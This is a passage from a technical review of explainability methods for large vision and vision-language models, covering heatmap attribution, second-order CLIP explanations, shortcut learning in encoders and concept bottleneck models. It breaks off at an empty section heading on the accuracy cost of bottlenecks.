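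HiLRP also agreed with estimated Shapley values about as well as Grad-CAM did on Swin and PVT-v2. On EfficientViT-B2, HiLRP agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.42 compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM.

The method did worst on the plain ViT-B/16, with a pointing score of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for Grad-CAM and 0.78 for AttnLRP. (The paper's text names MobileViT-v2 as the lowest, but its table gives 0.86 for that network.) It scored low on ViT-B/16 partly because it treats the attention weights as fixed. On ViT-B, whose design most large encoders share, AttnLRP's rule for attention localises better but more than doubles the error in conservation.

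The method can start from any number that the model computes, so it does not need a class score. For CLIP, Nishankar and colleagues used the similarity between an image and a caption,

s = cos(f_img(x), f_text(t)),

and kept the text t fixed so that all the relevance went to the pixels. A photograph of a koala had a similarity of 0.33 with a matching caption and 0.20 with "a photo of a car". The matching caption also put more positive relevance on the animal. The similarities themselves only show that CLIP recognised the koala. The evidence for the heatmaps is a few examples, and the researchers do not claim accurate localisation, since CLIP's evidence is spread widely over the image.

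### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

The two preprints share four authors but explain Grad-CAM's worst result differently. *HiLRP* attributes the failure to a missing feature map, claiming that linear attention leaves no grid of positions at the end of the network. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found a 7 × 7 grid there, the same size as Swin's. They also measured how unevenly activity was distributed over the grid in 20 images. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. They conclude that linear attention spreads information so evenly that the peak of the map no longer lies on the object.

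The benchmark's account is more convincing because it rests on a measurement. Grad-CAM also could not have produced a score on EfficientViT without a feature map. Even activity is still only a plausible explanation for the misplaced peaks, because the two networks compared differ in many ways.

The papers are not independent evidence for the failure itself, because most of their pointing scores are identical to two decimals. However, *HiLRP* reports using 100 images for its full comparison, while the benchmark reports 1,000. The number of images affects whether the scores support the claim that Grad-CAM is worse than random. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 0.03, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 is clearly below the random score of 0.61. With 100 images, the margin is about 0.10, and the difference could be due to chance.

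### Architecture or size

The eight networks in the benchmark have between 9 and 88 million parameters. Their results are evidence that architecture matters, but they provide almost no evidence about the effect of scale. Because the networks also differ in size, the benchmark does not fully isolate the effect of architecture. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and draw conclusions only about which methods fail where, not about exactly how large the differences are.

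The only comparison within one family is between the EfficientViT networks with 9 and 24 million parameters. Grad-CAM's pointing score was lower for the larger network (0.55 against 0.70), but Grad-CAM++'s was higher (0.56 against 0.44). The largest DINOv3 encoder has 78 times as many weights as ViT-B/16, and finding out whether heatmaps get worse between those sizes would require the same test on plain ViTs of increasing size.

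### A limit for some methods on any network

Some limits of heatmap methods aren't specific to transformers. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have two properties that seem desirable. They are complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a baseline. They are also linear, so if a model is the sum of two others, its heatmap is the sum of theirs.

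*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that any method with both properties can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The proof requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet. The result covers inferences about how the output responds near the given input, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, and what a person should change to get a different decision.

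Even for a model with one input, a complete method's score can't show whether a small change to that input would raise or lower the output. Let x be a pixel with value 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image, and compare f(x) = 0.6x with g(x) = 2.6x − 2x². Both models output 0 for the baseline and 0.6 for the image, so completeness alone forces the method to give x a score of 0.6 in both cases. But making the pixel slightly darker lowers the output of f and raises the output of g.

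This theorem applies to a single fixed model, whereas the result of Caraker and colleagues requires similar features and separately trained models. The theorem does not prove that every heatmap is useless, because it does not cover methods that lack one of the two properties, and it might not cover a user who already knows more about the model. It does weaken the case for conservation as a sign of quality, since conservation is a form of completeness.

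Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first. Running the model repeatedly on inputs changed to suit that question can answer it better than many complex heatmap methods.

### What repeated runs cost on a large encoder

Each run of an encoder takes roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter and token, if one ignores the products inside attention. A RISE heatmap with 4,000 masks therefore requires the following:

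| Encoder | Parameters | Tokens | Operations for 4,000 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 196 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Encoder about the size of the largest DINOv3 | 7 billion | 256 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

The larger encoder needs about 106 times as much computation. On a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, one heatmap would take about 1.3 seconds for the small model and 143 seconds for the large one. A test with 1,000 images would take 22 minutes for the small model and 40 hours for the large one. A greedy search over all 256 patches of the larger model would need 32,896 runs, or about 20 minutes per image. In a multimodal chat model, each mask also requires a run of the language model.

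A gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass, usually about as much computation as three forward passes. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM averaged 27 milliseconds per image, while the masking methods RISE and occlusion averaged 670 milliseconds and 11 seconds. These timings are rough, as SmoothGrad, which averages several gradients, came out faster than a single gradient. The ratio between masking and gradient times does not depend on model size, but both take longer on larger models. Users of the largest encoders therefore have a strong incentive to choose gradient methods, even though masking makes the fewest assumptions about the network.

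## How training for many tasks makes one prediction harder to explain

A heatmap method needs a number to explain. For an ImageNet classifier, that number is always the score for one of 1,000 fixed classes. Large vision models mostly produce other kinds of output. Of the 20 foundation models that Kazmierczak and colleagues list, 16 accept images. Twelve of those output text, and the other four output a similarity score, boxes around objects, outlines of objects or new images. Anyone explaining such a model must first decide which number represents its answer, and different choices lead to different explanations.

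### A zero-shot answer depends on the alternatives

With CLIP, the user writes the list of possible answers. Suppose an image scores 30 for "cat", 25 for "dog" and 29.5 for "tabby cat". (The scores are similarities multiplied by a constant, about 100 in CLIP.) The probability of "cat" against a single alternative is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_cat − s_alternative)).

Against "dog", the difference in scores is 5 and the probability of "cat" is 0.99. Against "tabby cat", the difference is 0.5 and the probability is only 0.62, although the image, the encoder and the score for "cat" are the same. Both labels are correct for a tabby, so the lower probability does not mean that the image is less likely to show a cat.

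The reasons change along with the probability. Suppose the scores are sums of contributions from two parts of the image and a constant:

| Part | "cat" | "dog" | "tabby cat" | "cat" minus "dog" | "cat" minus "tabby cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Striped coat | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 29.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The animal's coat favors "cat" over "dog", but it favors "tabby cat" over "cat". A heatmap for the "cat" score alone shows neither preference, because it gives the coat a value of 2 whichever label "cat" is compared with. An ImageNet classifier also compares classes, but its list of alternatives is fixed.

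The probability is also a worse target to explain than the difference between the scores, because its gradient is P(1 − P) times the gradient of that difference. This factor is 0.0066 for "dog" and 0.235 for "tabby cat". A patch that affects both differences equally would therefore look about 35 times weaker in the map for "cat" against "dog", only because the model is more certain there.

The wording of the answers can also affect a prediction. Bommasani and colleagues describe how accurately the language model GPT-3 judged film reviews depending on which of two similar phrases followed the review. They ask whether such differences come from one mechanism or several. CLIP also embeds "a cat" and "a photo of a cat" differently, so an explanation for one wording may not hold for the other.

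### The similarity between an image and a caption

CLIP's similarity is the product of two embeddings,

s = g(a) · h(b),

where g encodes the image a and h encodes the caption b. If the caption stays fixed, an ordinary heatmap can show which patches raised the similarity, but not which words they matched. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) goes further and says that integrated gradients cannot be applied to such models, because the similarity comes from interactions between the two inputs. That is too strong, since with a fixed caption the similarity is an ordinary function of the image. But the heatmap does leave out the matches. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) therefore calls for second-order methods, which score pairs of inputs.

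For example, suppose a patch with a dog adds (0.6, 0) to the image embedding and a patch with sand adds (0, 0.4). In the caption, "dog" adds (0.5, 0) and "snow" adds (0.1, −0.5). Multiplying these vectors gives a score for each pair:

| | "dog" | "snow" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Sand patch | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Sum | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

A heatmap contains only the last column. It shows that the sand lowers the similarity, but not that the conflict is with "snow".

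Real encoders aren't simple sums, so Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. They start from

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b),

where f is the similarity, r_a is a black image and r_b is a caption of meaningless padding tokens. They then follow a straight line from each reference to the real input and average the derivatives of the embedding along the way. With J^a and J^b for these averages, the score for input value i of the image and j of the caption is

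A_ij = (a − r_a)_i × (Σ_k J^a_ki J^b_kj) × (b − r_b)_j.

The sum over k runs over the numbers in the embedding. The method depends on the two encoders working separately, so it does not cover models that mix image and text earlier.

Apart from rounding, the pair scores add up to the starting expression. They add up to the similarity itself only if the three reference terms are close to zero, which is doubtful for CLIP. The photograph of a koala in the *HiLRP* paper had a similarity of 0.20 even with a caption about a car. If each reference term were also 0.20, the pair scores for the photograph and its matching caption would add up to 0.13 instead of their similarity of 0.33.

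Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP models match objects with the right words in a caption, and that mismatches lower the caption's score. This ability varies greatly between types of object and changes markedly on images unlike the training data.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, use masking instead of gradients. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random patches and words and fits the formula

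s ≈ e₀ + Σ e_i + Σ e_ij,

with one term for each visible patch or word and one for each visible pair. Because CLIP encodes images and texts separately, 100 masked images and 100 masked captions need only 200 encoder runs but give 10,000 similarities. The user can also choose to hide few tokens at a time, so that the inputs stay recognisable. In tests on two standard image collections, explanations with pairs did better than ordinary heatmaps.

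Explanations that include pairs of tokens are more faithful but also much longer and more complicated. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens form 25,425 pairs, or 5,880 counting only pairs of a patch and a caption token. Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping the 72 most important tokens, which still leaves 2,556 pairs.

### Outlines of objects

A segmentation model, which outlines objects, gives a separate answer for every pixel. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, turn these answers into one number by averaging the probability of a class over a region:

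s = Σ M_i p_i / Σ M_i,

where M_i is 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 outside, and p_i is the probability of the class at pixel i. To test a heatmap, they cover the fifth of the region's pixels with the highest scores and measure how far s falls. They then do the same with pixels outside the region. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.45 in the first test and to 0.72 in the second, the relative drops are 50 and 20 per cent. They call the ratio, here 0.4, leakage, and they consider low values good.

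In a comparison of four methods on three segmentation CNNs, a masking method found the pixels with the largest effect inside the region. A gradient method was the fastest and gave the most stable maps. A third method, which produces broader maps, did best on an insertion test.

The leakage measure is questionable because, like tests with boxes around objects, it penalises a faithful heatmap when the model uses the surroundings. The regions also come from people's annotations, so s describes the model's confidence in the true outline, not in its own. Neither problem is specific to CNNs. Segment Anything, a foundation model that outlines whatever the user points to, also does not name a class, so for such a model p_i would have to be the probability that the pixel belongs to the outlined object.

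Sometimes a model outlines an object because of something in a different image. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) studies models that receive an example image with a marked object and look for the same kind of object in a new image. Its method scores the example's pixels, but the scores are positive inside the marked object and negative outside it because of the marking, not because of a measured effect. The method also smooths the edge of the marking, mainly because the resulting maps look more coherent.

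### Generated answers

A multimodal chat model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and everything written so far. The probability of a whole response is the product

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …,

where every factor also depends on the image and the question. One can explain a single token, a phrase or the whole response. Gu and colleagues explain the probability of the answer's first token, which suits questions that the model can answer with "yes" or "no". In a longer response, evidence from the image may first affect some intermediate words, which then affect the answer.

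*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap is important evidence. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches when the researchers measured only direct contributions to the answer, 51st when they followed the strongest path through the intermediate words, and second when they added up all the paths.

Their method, VTRACE, first estimates the direct contribution of every token to every later one, and stores these numbers in a matrix W. It then computes

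R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I,

where W² covers paths with one intermediate token, W³ covers paths with two, and γ sets how much longer paths count. Suppose γ = 1 and the cap contributes 0.05 to the answer directly. It also contributes 0.5 to the word "wearing", which contributes 0.6 to the answer, and 0.4 to "badge", which contributes 0.5. The total is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.55, eleven times the direct contribution.

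Image patches also tend to rank below words, including answer letters and punctuation. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two existing methods ranked no image patch among the top ten tokens. To correct for this, VTRACE hides the image, then the text, then both, and measures how far the logarithm of the response's probability falls each time. If the drops are 2, 3 and 4, the Shapley value of the image is ½ × (2 + 4 − 3) = 1.5 and that of the text is 2.5. VTRACE then rescales the image scores to make up 1.5/4, or 37.5 per cent, of the total. In the dog example, this brought seven patches into the top ten.

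The researchers compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual questions, mainly using the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL. When they ranked patches and words together, VTRACE raised the average insertion score by 7.1 per cent and lowered the deletion score by 18 per cent. This comparison slightly favours VTRACE, because its rescaling and the tests both measure how hiding tokens changes the probability of the response. But rescaling does not change the order of the patches relative to each other, and VTRACE also did best when the researchers ranked only patches. On the MMStar questions, its insertion score was 0.600, compared with 0.563 for the next best method.

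The tests keep the original response fixed and measure how probable it remains when parts of the input are missing. Once the response contains the word "officer", the model may predict many of the following words from the text alone. The tests do not show what the model would have written if the cap had been missing from the start.

### A linear probe in a hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a linear probe on a frozen encoder to detect pneumonia in its own chest scans. It can print the probe's 768 weights and report that the 212th number in the embedding contributed most to a diagnosis, but nobody knows what that number represents.

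The size of each embedding number's contribution to a score is partly arbitrary. Take an embedding of two numbers, z = (3, 1), and weights w = (2, 0). The score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, and all of it comes from the first number. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives z = (1.41, 2.83) and w = (1.41, 1.41). The score is still 6, but now 2 comes from the first number and 4 from the second. If the encoder had produced the rotated embeddings, with weights rotated to match, the hospital's patients would have received the same diagnoses, but the explanations would have divided each score differently among the numbers.

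The direction of w as a whole does not have this problem, so the hospital could train a second probe to recognise the scanner type and compare the two weight vectors. If they point in similar directions, the pneumonia probe may be relying on the scanner type. This check works only for properties that someone already suspects matter and that the hospital has recorded.

### One model or many

If hundreds of systems use the same encoder, it would help to explain the encoder once. Bommasani and colleagues discuss how far this could work, using the name "one model–many models". At one extreme, a foundation model uses a limited set of general mechanisms for all its tasks, and understanding them is enough to understand every system adapted from it. At the other, the model is a collection of separate experts, and each adaptation needs its own study. They think it unlikely, for example, that the parameters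 GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate into French. They consider it an open question where foundation models lie between these extremes.

Every system built on a frozen vision encoder performs the same computation up to the embedding, so an explanation of how the encoder detects stripes or contours applies to all of them. But each system's probe weights the embedding differently, so an explanation of why one system gave a particular answer does not carry over to the others. For instance, the DINOv2 probes for outlining objects and for estimating distance used different parts of a shared dictionary of concepts, which puts the encoder somewhere between the two extremes.

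Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so even the part of an explanation that covers the shared encoder needs to be checked again. It may also be unclear whether two systems share an encoder. *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?* (2026) lists SigLIP as the basis of two medical models, ConceptCLIP and MedSigLIP. This can mean that the developers started from SigLIP's weights or only that they used its design or training method. An explanation of particular features in the original encoder would carry over only if the developers started from its weights, and only to the extent that further training left those features intact.

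Bommasani and colleagues warn against generalising from single explanations. A heatmap that highlights the horizontal line in a handwritten 7 easily gives the impression that the model recognises all sevens this way. They suggest first finding a mechanism, such as the one for adding numbers, and then testing whether the model uses it in other tasks, such as word problems.

### Shortcuts that pass from the encoder to its users

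A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand language but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). A shortcut in an encoder can affect every system that uses the encoder, whereas a shortcut in a single-task network affects only that task.

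In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in four encoders. Two were CLIP and PubMedCLIP, which is CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. The other two, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, learn to give similar embeddings to differently cropped and coloured copies of the same image. All four used a ResNet-50, so the study provides little evidence about ViTs.

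To see why an encoder treats two images as similar, they used BiLRP, which applies relevance propagation to pairs of images. The method makes a heatmap R_k for each number k in the embedding, on both images x and x′, and combines them:

B_ij = Σ_k R_k,i(x) × R_k,j(x′).

A high value means patch i in one image and patch j in the other together raise the similarity. The method needs no labels or downstream task.

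In the medical experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The data combined 2,597 negative images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 342 positive and 193 negative images from a GitHub collection. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent. It was right about every NIH image in the test, but it wrongly found COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the negative GitHub images. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of positive images as similar because of writing on the scans.

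The 40 per cent is a rough figure because it represents about ten errors on only 25 negative test images from GitHub. The experiment also cannot show how much of the problem came from the encoder. All the positive training images came from GitHub, but only 168 of the 2,720 negative ones did, so training on this mixture strongly favours any classifier that recognises the source of an image instead of the disease. The published results include no comparison with a supervised network for this task.

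In the experiments with ImageNet photographs, the researchers trained classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and BarlowTwins matched the trucks themselves. For fish, all three encoders responded to the people in the pictures and hardly to the fish. To remove the connection between these cues and the classes, the researchers then added a logo to every truck image and tested only on fish images with people, with the classes rebalanced.

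| Accuracy in per cent | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |

The last row is the strongest evidence in the study. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that respond most to text, nearly all of the loss from the logos disappeared, which shows that the explanation had identified a real cause. The fish results are less clear, because the supervised network also lost 2.0 points on pictures with people. CLIP lost only slightly more, 2.7 points, while BarlowTwins lost 7.5.

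Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts more to the training methods than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match images with captions. SimCLR and BarlowTwins benefit when a person is in the middle of a picture, because that person is likely to appear in most crops of it. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different images than the other two, so the comparison does not separate the effects of method and data.

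Some researchers recommend correcting the encoder instead of each system that uses it, because every new system would otherwise need the same repair. However, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Text is irrelevant to diagnosing COVID-19, but a model that reads street signs needs it. An explanation of the encoder can show that it responds strongly to text, but someone still has to decide for each use whether that is a fault.

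A shortcut may also have no visible location in the image. PatchCore, a system for finding defects in manufactured goods, compares features from a frozen pretrained network. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 when the researchers switched to better software for shrinking the images. The old software had left fine pixel noise in the images, and the system depended on it. Blurring the input raised the score to 0.97 with the old software and 0.96 with the new.

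Vision transformers can also rely on shortcuts. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde (2025) reports finding and reducing reliance on image artefacts in two CNNs and in recent vision transformers, using four medical datasets. Some artefacts occurred naturally, and others were introduced under controlled conditions. Neither Pahde nor Kauffmann and colleagues tested encoders for driving.

### Tracing an answer to its training images

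The next step after finding a shortcut is to look for the images the model learned it from. The hospital can search the scans it used to train its probe, but usually not the scans someone else used to train the encoder. Zhang and Metaxas (2023) complain in *On the Challenges and Perspectives of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that developers do not release the training data of foundation models, and that outsiders can use some models only through an online interface. However, *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?* lists public datasets as the source of training data for several medical models, including UniMedCLIP and CXR-CLIP.

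In the COVID-19 experiment, the reliance on writing could have come from the image-text pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP, from the radiology images added for PubMedCLIP, or from both. OpenAI has not released its pairs, so nobody outside the company can check them.

Access alone would not solve the problem, because the datasets are so large. The main part of DINOv3's training data has 1,689 million images. Storing an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each image, at two bytes per number, would take about 14 terabytes. A single processor running at 10¹⁴ operations per second would take almost two years to compute them with an encoder of 7 billion weights. This would be feasible for a large company but for few hospitals.

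The search would also return only the images that the model considers most similar to the one in question. To find out whether they caused the answer, one would have to train the encoder again without them and compare

effect = f(trained on all images) − f(trained without the selected images).

Doing that for individual answers takes far too much computation with an encoder of this size. There may also be no small set of images that explains an answer. If CLIP learned to use logos because millions of captions mention company names, removing any thousand of those image-caption pairs would probably change nothing, even though the pairs together are responsible.

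### When broad training reduces shortcuts

Broad training can also weaken a shortcut. Suppose that half of one hospital's scans show pneumonia, and that a mark from the scanner appears on 90 per cent of those scans and 10 per cent of the rest. A scan with the mark then shows pneumonia 90 per cent of the time. If nine more hospitals with the same number of scans and the same share of pneumonia join, and the mark appears on 10 per cent of their scans with or without pneumonia, the figure falls to 64 per cent, which makes the mark a much less useful cue. A cue that all ten hospitals share, such as a type of scanner reserved for the sickest patients, would be just as useful as before.

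Zhang and Metaxas expect this kind of benefit because, they write, medical foundation models typically learn from many centres, scanners and protocols. They do not measure it, and Baxter and Germani report instead that single centres train most such models on single datasets. Training a model for one task does not prevent it from relying on confounders either. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the unfavourable results of an audit that tested hundreds of these models for reliance on confounders such as arrows on the images.

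The standard versions of SimCLR and BarlowTwins, trained only on ImageNet, lost 3.6 and 7.5 points on fish pictures with people. CLIP, trained on a far broader collection, lost only 2.7. With the truck logos, CLIP was the only encoder with a substantial loss. Broad training with captions seems to have made CLIP less dependent on the people and more dependent on the logos, although the difference in training method could also explain this.

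A broadly trained encoder may still record the scanner's mark, because it could be useful for some other task. If the hospital then trains its probe only on its own scans, where the mark predicts pneumonia 90 per cent of the time, the probe can learn the shortcut even if the encoder's training never linked the mark to the disease.

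## Models that explain through concepts, prototypes or written reasons

The hospital's linear probe was hard to interpret because nobody knew what the 768 numbers in the embedding meant. Developers can instead design a model whose answers depend on things people understand, such as named properties, example images or written steps. If such a model were as accurate as an opaque one and its explanations were faithful, developers would not have to choose between capability and transparency. Of the explainable-by-design methods in the survey by Kazmierczak and colleagues, about 30 are concept bottlenecks, about 30 make a model reason in written steps, a dozen make it write a justification next to its answer, and only three use prototypes.

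### A bird and three concepts

A concept bottleneck has two parts. The concept extractor, usually a large encoder with a small layer on top, turns the image into scores for a list of named concepts. A linear layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the concept scores.

Suppose a model distinguishes two red birds, the northern cardinal and the summer tanager, by three concepts. For one photograph, it computes the following:

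| Concept | Concept score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager | Contribution to cardinal | Contribution to tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red feathers | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Crest | 0.1 | 3 | −2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Cone-shaped bill | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The model answers "tanager" by a margin of 0.1. A birdwatcher who sees that the bird does have a crest, lying flat, can raise the crest score from 0.1 to 1. The total for cardinal then rises to 5.6 and the total for tanager falls to 1.2, so the model's answer changes to "cardinal". Researchers call such a correction an intervention. A heatmap gives the user nothing to correct in this way.

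The table explains the last step exactly, but it explains the decision only if the score called "crest" measures whether the bird has a crest.

### Where the concept scores come from

In the original design, developers usually train the extractor on human labels for every concept and then train the linear layer to predict the class. CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, has labels for 112 concepts such as bill shape and feather pattern, but few other datasets have similar labels.

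Newer designs use foundation models instead. A language model lists concepts that might help recognise each class, and CLIP scores how well each image matches each concept. Some designs, such as LaBo, apply the linear layer directly to these scores, so they need CLIP for every new image. Others, such as Label-free CBM, train a separate network to imitate CLIP's scores. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a text describes.

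*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from three foundation models with human labels on CUB, Shapes3D (computer-generated pictures of simple objects) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). In the table, the first number is precision, the share of detected concepts that are really there, and the second is recall, the share of the concepts present that the model detects. Both are averaged over the concepts.

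| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA, a chat model | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

These results justify doubting whether CLIP's concept scores reflect what is in the image, at least for these datasets. All three models did worst on colours and simple shapes, which must have appeared many times in their training data. Debole and colleagues suspect this is because the artificial pictures look too different from the training images. They tested a small version of LLaVA, and larger or newer models may label better. But developers of concept bottlenecks tend to avoid very large models because labelling a whole dataset with them takes a lot of computation.

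### Leakage

A concept score leaks if it carries information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a celebrity is male. Its score for "young" might also respond to the name of a basketball team written in the picture, because that helps with the prediction. A user would then read "young" as a reason for the answer when the real reason was the team name.

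To measure leakage, they sort the concepts by how strongly the human labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They then train two simple classifiers on only the first concept, two more on the first two concepts, and so on. In each pair, one classifier receives the human labels and the other receives the model's concept scores. If irrelevant concepts predict the class better through the model's scores than through the human labels, the scores must contain something extra. With F_ℓ for the F1 score of a classifier that uses the first ℓ concepts, the measure is

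LEAK = Σ max(F_ℓ(scores) − F_ℓ(labels), 0) / Σ (1 − F_ℓ(labels)).

For example, suppose the values for three concepts are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 from the labels, and 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 from the scores. The gaps are 0.3, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.55. The denominator is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so LEAK is 0.55. A value of 0 means no measurable leakage, and 1 is the maximum.

| Dataset | Bottleneck | Classes (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | LEAK |
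|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3D | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

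On Shapes3D, Label-free CBM finds the target object almost as reliably as the bottleneck with human labels, although its concept scores are far worse. The low AUC values are hard to take literally, because random scores would normally get 0.5. They are more useful as a ranking, which broadly agrees with a separate measure of whether each score tracks only one concept. On CelebA, that measure was 0.74 for the bottleneck with human labels and 0.29 for Label-free CBM. A single score that was equally informative about 13 or 14 of the 39 concepts would get 0.29.

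Human labels do not prevent leakage either. The bottleneck trained on them had a LEAK value of 0.41 on CelebA, and the scores for "big lips" and "bald" contributed most to it.

The values near zero on CUB offer limited reassurance, because LEAK counts only the information that a model's scores have beyond the human labels, and the labels for 112 bird concepts are already very informative. Label-free CBM recognises species about as well as the bottleneck with human labels but gets the concepts mostly wrong. Its explanations would mislead a user about the birds even without any measurable leakage.

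### Random words as concepts

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and with terms from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, which has 100 classes, linear concept bottlenecks still classified more than 85 per cent of the images correctly.

This is possible because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. If z is the embedding, W_c the layer that computes the concept scores and W_f the layer that computes the class scores, then

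W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z,

which is an ordinary linear probe. Take the embedding z = (3, 1) and a probe with the weights (2, 0), which gives a score of 6. Now add two meaningless concepts, "yeoxs" with the direction (1, 1) and "hboxpfschan" with the direction (1, −1). Their scores are 4 and 2. If the last layer gives each of them a weight of 1, the class score is again 6. The model would report that "yeoxs" contributed 4 and "hboxpfschan" contributed 2, and the arithmetic would be correct.

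Tapli and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of such a model does not depend on its concepts. This holds when the model has many concepts that point in enough different directions. The random list had 2,500 entries, more than the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50 embedding. A layer with only three concepts would discard most of the embedding, so the choice of concepts would matter a great deal. Results on CUB fit this explanation. LaBo's reported accuracy was 81 per cent, but Debole and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.27 when it used only the 112 standard concepts. They note that the original tests of such models used up to ten thousand concepts, and suspect that long lists let more information through whether or not the concepts mean anything. The two LaBo figures use different measures and possibly different versions of CLIP, so the length of the list is probably not the only cause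 of the gap.

As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step (a ReLU) inside the concept extractor, so that the layers no longer merge into one. They write that this forces predictions to pass genuinely through the concepts. With random strings, accuracy did fall by roughly 25 points, from about 85 per cent to about 60 per cent, but it remained far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing. Even with the nonlinear step, the scores for meaningless strings vary from image to image in ways that a classifier can learn.

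They also propose testing the concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for suitable concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings, equivalent to 39, 90 and 96 equally strong concepts out of 100. On CUB, the values were 4.31, 4.49 and 4.55, so the test barely separated real bird attributes from Roman law. The test also measures only how selective the scores are, so a concept that stands out clearly on the wrong images would pass.

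### What a bottleneck costs in accuracy

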